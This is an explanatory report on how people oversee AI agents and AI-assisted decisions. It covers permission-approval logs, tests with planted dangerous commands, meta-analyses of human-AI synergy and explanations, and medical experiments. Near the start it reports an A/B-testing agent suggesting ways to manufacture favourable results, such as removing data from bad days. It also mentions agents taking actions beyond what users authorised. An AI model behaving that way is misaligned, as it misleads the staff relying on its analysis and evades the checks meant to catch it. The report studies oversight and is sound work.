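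Other agents comply too readily with what users want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users see different versions of a product. Staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to manufacture them, such as removing data from unfavourable days. Some staff got it to find any seven-day period with a statistically significant effect.

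If a new version has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding one. With ten unrelated tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Overlapping seven-day periods are related, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows with every look. An analyst doing this by hand would eventually run out of time, while an agent can easily keep searching. The company's audit now separates exploration from confirmation. The agent may look anywhere while debugging a test, but a decision to launch should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration that staff fixed beforehand.

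### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Agents that can change files or send data often ask for permission first. Each request calls for a single yes or no, and companies can log the answers. Most of the public data come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that Claude Code can safely run with fewer interruptions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission requests by August 2026, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure. Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent submitted for approval. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which found that in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made most decisions about what to do and the agent made most decisions about how to do it. In a data analysis,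 a decision about how to do the work, such as how to weight the farms, can change the result.

Many actions run without a request for approval. About half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets certain commands run automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, takes its figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions. New users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session.

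Agents also stop on their own. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post on the same study, reports that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. At Anthropic, agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. People weren't necessarily reviewing the agents' work during that time, since an agent that finishes at six in the evening may wait until morning.

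### What approval logs leave out

A 97% approval rate could come from careless reviewers or from careful reviewers of an agent that rarely does anything dangerous. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. One reviewer rejects all 10, along with 290 harmless requests that she considers unnecessary. Another rejects one dangerous request and 299 harmless ones. Both approve 97%. The log also doesn't record whether someone read a request, understood it or checked it against anything else. A 39% rejection rate for plans is equally ambiguous, since people may have examined the plans closely or just wanted something different.

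Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the earlier evidence that reviewers' attention drops when errors are rare. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

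The testers knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and they worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on her own company's files. The comparison with auto mode also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or auto mode would block a harmless one. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

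Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may prefer manual approval for riskier work, so this is much weaker evidence than the test with planted commands.

A company could plant errors in analyses too. It could have its agent occasionally use an indefensible method, such as counting only the shops where sales rose, and record whether the analyst objects before it reveals the error. This would produce a real overreliance rate, which the choice between two reasonable measures of productivity does not.

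## Pooled results and the limits of the experiments

A company that plants errors in its agents' work learns how its own staff respond. Most companies have no such data and must rely on published experiments, whose results often conflict. Researchers therefore use meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and usually give more weight to the more precise ones.

### What a result is compared with

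Suppose people doing a task are right 72% of the time without help, and an AI alone is right 80% of the time. People who see its recommendation are right 76% of the time, and people who also see an explanation are right 77% of the time. Whether that 77% is a success depends on the comparison:

| Benchmark | Difference | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (72%) | +5 points | +0.5 |
| People with the AI but no explanation (76%) | +1 point | +0.1 |
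| The better of people alone and AI alone (80%) | −3 points | −0.3 |

Hedges' *g* lets researchers pool results from tasks scored in different units. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, with a slight reduction for small samples. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

Only the comparison in the last row tests for full complementarity, which this literature often calls synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, this would be a loss of 2.3 points.

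Human–AI combinations did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse when the AI was stronger. Performance fell on decision-making tasks, while results were significantly better on content-creation tasks. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence produced synergy.

People can still make better decisions with AI advice despite these losses. A combination that beats the person but not the AI is an improvement for a company whose staff now decide alone and that must keep a person in charge. A company that could let the AI decide by itself should use the stricter benchmark.

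Chance makes the stricter test slightly harder to pass. When people and the AI are equally good, whichever happens to score higher in the experiment becomes the benchmark. With 50 people working alone, this raises the benchmark by only about 0.06 standard deviations on average, so it can't account for most of the loss.

### Explanations with and without feedback

The loss could partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 370 results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

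| Synergy (*g*, 95% credible interval) | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback made no detectable difference where the AI gave no explanation. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because a recruiter who discovers that the AI is often wrong when it cites a gap in employment can start to discount that reason. Without feedback, she can judge the reason only by how convincing it sounds.

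The evidence is limited, however. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways. The 24 results that combine feedback with explanations come from just four papers, on tasks such as predicting rearrest and classifying reviews. The direction of the effect held when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies, but such adjustments are of limited use with only four papers. A simple rule also doesn't fit the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, in which participants learned the right answer after every decision but narratives still didn't make them significantly more accurate.

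Feedback can teach people both to predict better on their own and to judge how much weight to give an AI's advice, but each may require a different model. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 288 people predicted house prices. Transparent models, especially those with few factors, helped people make better predictions on their own later. Black-box and more complex models were better for learning how much weight to give the AI's advice. A firm training junior staff might therefore choose a different model from a firm that only wants good joint decisions.

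Many managers would struggle to learn either lesson, because the feedback on their decisions is late or incomplete.

### The average effect of adding an explanation

To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers have to compare people who see only the AI's recommendation with people who see the same recommendation and an explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies (from 27 articles) that compared explained AI advice with either no AI or unexplained advice.

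| AI advice with an explanation, compared with | Participants | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI advice without an explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from the recommendation. An effect of 0.09 is about one percentage point on a task where individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. This gain is compatible with the −0.31 above, because that figure compares the human–AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone. As in the first table, an explanation can add a point and still leave the pair three points behind the AI alone.

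Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as how researchers assigned participants to groups and whether they excluded people afterwards. The effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14, and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

The kind of explanation mattered little. The effect was 0.11 for lists of contributing factors, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what change to the input would have produced a different answer. These differences could easily be due to chance, so they aren't a reason for designers to prefer one kind.

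The small average conceals large gains and losses in a few results, but after Haag removed five unusual ones, the rest averaged 0.10 and varied little more than chance would produce. Most of these explanations seem to have had little effect on accuracy, though they may still have changed how much people relied on the AI.

The analysis covers only classification tasks, so it can't settle questions about demand forecasts or prices. Most of the explanations it covers are factor lists, examples or counterfactuals, so its averages are a poor guide to the narrative explanations that language models now write.

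### When checking is easier than doing the task

Some tasks suit explanations better than others. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, studied inspection in a factory and in radiology. They started from the idea that people can't easily check an unexplained prediction against their own knowledge, and report that explanations improved performance.

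Inspection is a good candidate because checking an explanation can take much less time than doing the task. An inspector might need ten minutes to examine a whole circuit board, but only one to examine a joint the AI has marked as cracked. Suppose her time costs €60 an hour, the AI is wrong on 5% of boards, and each error costs €100. A check that catches every error saves an average of €5 per board. Examining the whole board costs €10, so she should accept the AI's answer instead. If looking at the marked joint is enough to tell whether the AI is right, the check costs €1 and is worth making.

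This works only when the explanation points to something she can verify. The AI can show her where to look when it finds a defect, but if it finds none, it has no single spot to mark and she would have to search the whole board to be sure. Such explanations should therefore help people more with rejecting false alarms than with finding missed defects. In an office, it is easy to compare two invoices that the AI says are duplicates, but harder to check its claim that 400 invoices contain no duplicates.

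The argument fits the earlier contrast between the law school questions, where narratives helped, and Solve, where they didn't. But it doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues' participants deferred too much to the AI even though they could have checked its reasons against just ten past hiring decisions.

*Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 paper in *Management Science*, uses a mathematical model instead of an experiment to analyse the effort involved. Its decision maker has limited attention, and an explanation changes her belief about how good the AI's predictions are. A small amount of explanation reduces her effort but doesn't change her accuracy or reliance. More explanation makes her more accurate by reducing overreliance, but she also rejects more correct recommendations. A fuller explanation can increase her workload when she is short of time, faces a complex task and already doubts the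 AI, which is when she most needs help.

The model's prediction about overreliance is the opposite of what happened at Solve, where narratives made screeners follow GPT-4 more. The model may apply better to explanations that give people real evidence about an AI's quality than to persuasive text. It still gives designers a reason to measure time and fatigue as well as accuracy.

### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

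*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which written reasons helped doctors. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a scan and a short description, and randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

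Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

Some of the 7.2 points probably came from better diagnoses. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when prompted to reason step by step, compared with 15 for the short answer. Radiologists adopted about nine in ten of its correct diagnoses, so one more correct answer in 20 could by itself account for up to 4.5 points. The step-by-step format still did better when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this comparison also leaves out cases where AI support made a larger difference.

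The researchers think that the step-by-step explanations helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed 80.0% of the diagnoses at the top of a list, 30.4% of those with a step-by-step explanation and 30.6% of those in a short answer. The step-by-step explanations seem to have avoided the harm caused by the list, but they do not seem to have made errors easier to spot than a short answer did.

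GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The explanations therefore improved the doctors' work but didn't produce full complementarity.

### Laypeople and doctors judging skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, describes two experiments on how expertise changes the effect of an explanation. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. Participants saw its prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap of the areas that mattered, similar images, or a narrative written by a language model.

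| Change in laypeople's accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Narrative | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people defer more to the AI without helping them tell when it was right. Laypeople also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

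Yet the narrative group had the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right. The differences in overall gain between the explanations were not significant, but we can still use the table to estimate when extra deference helps. Compared with the prediction alone, the narrative raised accuracy by 4.8 points on images where the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points where the AI was wrong. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the narrative would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). A company might still reject the narrative if the AI's errors do much more harm than the errors it prevents.

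Laypeople were right 75.8% of the time with AI of any kind, compared with 69.7% without it. The AI was right 83.3% of the time, so people with AI again did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions barely reduced their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resistance to bad advice. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much.

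The doctors also left most of the AI's help unused. With the AI, their first answer was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right on about 79% of the cases. Counting correct second and third answers raised the doctors' score to about 60%, so they often listed the right disease without ranking it first. They may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were hesitant to act on any advice.

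The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and classified more of them than of the doctors as deferential. They counted people as deferential if they got none of the images right when the AI was wrong. That definition also includes people who didn't know the answers. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two such images wrong 78% of the time (0.885²). The difference between students and doctors may therefore reflect knowledge more than willingness to challenge the AI.

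Narratives raised the doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points and the prediction alone raised it by 25.8, a difference that could be due to chance. But narratives brought the doctors' confidence more into line with their accuracy, which could be useful in an organisation that escalates a case whenever the person deciding it feels unsure.

### Carrying the results into an organisation

Managers differ from most of the people in these experiments. They know their business better than an online volunteer does, but they may have less training in the particular judgment than a radiologist has. It is hard to predict how this would change the results. Expertise might help them spot a bad argument, or it might make them ignore good advice, as the skin experiment suggests.

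Researchers often have the AI make more errors than a company would tolerate, because they need enough errors to study. The laypeople in the skin experiment saw two wrong predictions in every 12. If the AI were right 98% of the time and people behaved the same way, the narrative's advantage over the prediction alone would grow from 2.9 points to about 4.6, but their behavior would probably change. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers caught fewer dangerous requests late in a session than early on. An experiment with many errors may therefore overstate how often staff would catch rare ones.

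The experiments are also short. Of the 370 results in the synergy analysis, all from laboratory or online settings, 332 come from studies with a single session. Someone who works with an AI for a year may learn its weaknesses or stop reading its explanations. In three datasets that recorded each decision, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals. These datasets can't show what happens after months of routine use.

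The experiments used old AI models. Vaccaro and colleagues published their analysis in 2024, so it does not cover models from 2025 and 2026, and both medical experiments used versions of GPT-4. The size of an effect measured in 2023 is therefore a weak guide to its size with a current product, although people have tended to defer to fluent text from several models.

Finally, researchers and journals may be more willing to publish a striking effect than a null result. Haag checked whether small studies reported larger effects than big ones, the usual sign of this bias, and found that they didn't. But the test can miss publication bias, and it doesn't detect when researchers try several measures and report the best one. The larger effects in studies at high risk of bias suggest that weak methods, at least, have inflated the average.

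### Testing a display with planted errors

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by testing its own display on its own staff. It should first consider whether the explanation could help anyone, because if even an ideal reader couldn't use it to make better decisions, a test with staff is unnecessary. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it could improve a specified decision. They separate the largest improvement that anyone could achieve with it, the part of that improvement that people don't already achieve, and the change in what people actually do.

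To measure the change in behaviour, a company needs cases with known answers. For expense claims, it could proceed like this:

1. Run the current AI on old claims that auditors have already settled, and keep those it gets wrong. These are more realistic than errors that someone invents.
2. Mix some of them into the normal queue, along with old claims that the AI gets right. The right ones show how often staff reject good advice.
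3. Randomly choose which reviewers see an explanation with each recommendation and which see the recommendation alone.
4. Stop every decision on a planted claim before any money moves, and tell the reviewer afterwards.
5. Compare how often the two groups override the wrong recommendations and the right ones, and how long they take.

The company should tell staff that such tests happen, without saying when. It should choose its measures and the length of the test in advance. A third group that decides without AI would show how well people decide alone. The AI's own accuracy is already known, so the company could then test for full complementarity.

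Planted errors shouldn't be much more common than real ones, or reviewers will start looking for them. The method also needs cases with a right answer. For prices, a company can instead ignore a random share of overrides, as Zalando did, and compare profits.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose reviewers who see only the recommendation override 40% of the wrong ones, and the company wants to know whether an explanation lowers this to 30%. It needs enough cases that a real fall of this size would produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time, which is called 80% power. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of wrong recommendations per group is

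*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With 0.40 and 0.30, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353. A slightly more exact version gives 356.

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, each group has to make about 7,100 decisions to encounter 356 wrong ones, so the whole test takes about 14,200 decisions. Planting errors to raise the share to 10% would halve that total, but could also make reviewers more alert than usual.

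The fall from 40% to 30% would lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, because it affects 5% of cases. A company that compared only overall error rates might be looking for a rise from 3.0% to 3.5%, and would need almost 20,000 decisions per group to detect it. Looking at wrong recommendations separately is much more efficient, provided that the company also checks whether the explanation reduces mistaken overrides of right ones. A reduction of just over half a percentage point in the rate of mistaken overrides would cancel the loss.

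These figures assume that every decision is independent. In practice, a careful reviewer catches many errors and a careless one catches few, so 20 decisions by one person tell the company less than 20 decisions by different people. If it assigns whole reviewers to a display, it should multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations per reviewer and *ρ* measures how similar one reviewer's responses are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.1:

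| Wrong recommendations per reviewer | Multiplier | Reviewers per group | Decisions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 52 | 20,800 |

Spreading the test over more people therefore requires fewer decisions in total. A company with only a dozen reviewers could instead randomise the display for each case, so everyone works both with and without explanations. Comparing each reviewer with herself removes most of the penalty for clustering. But what she learns from an explanation in one case may affect her next decision without one, which would make the displays' effects look more alike than they are.
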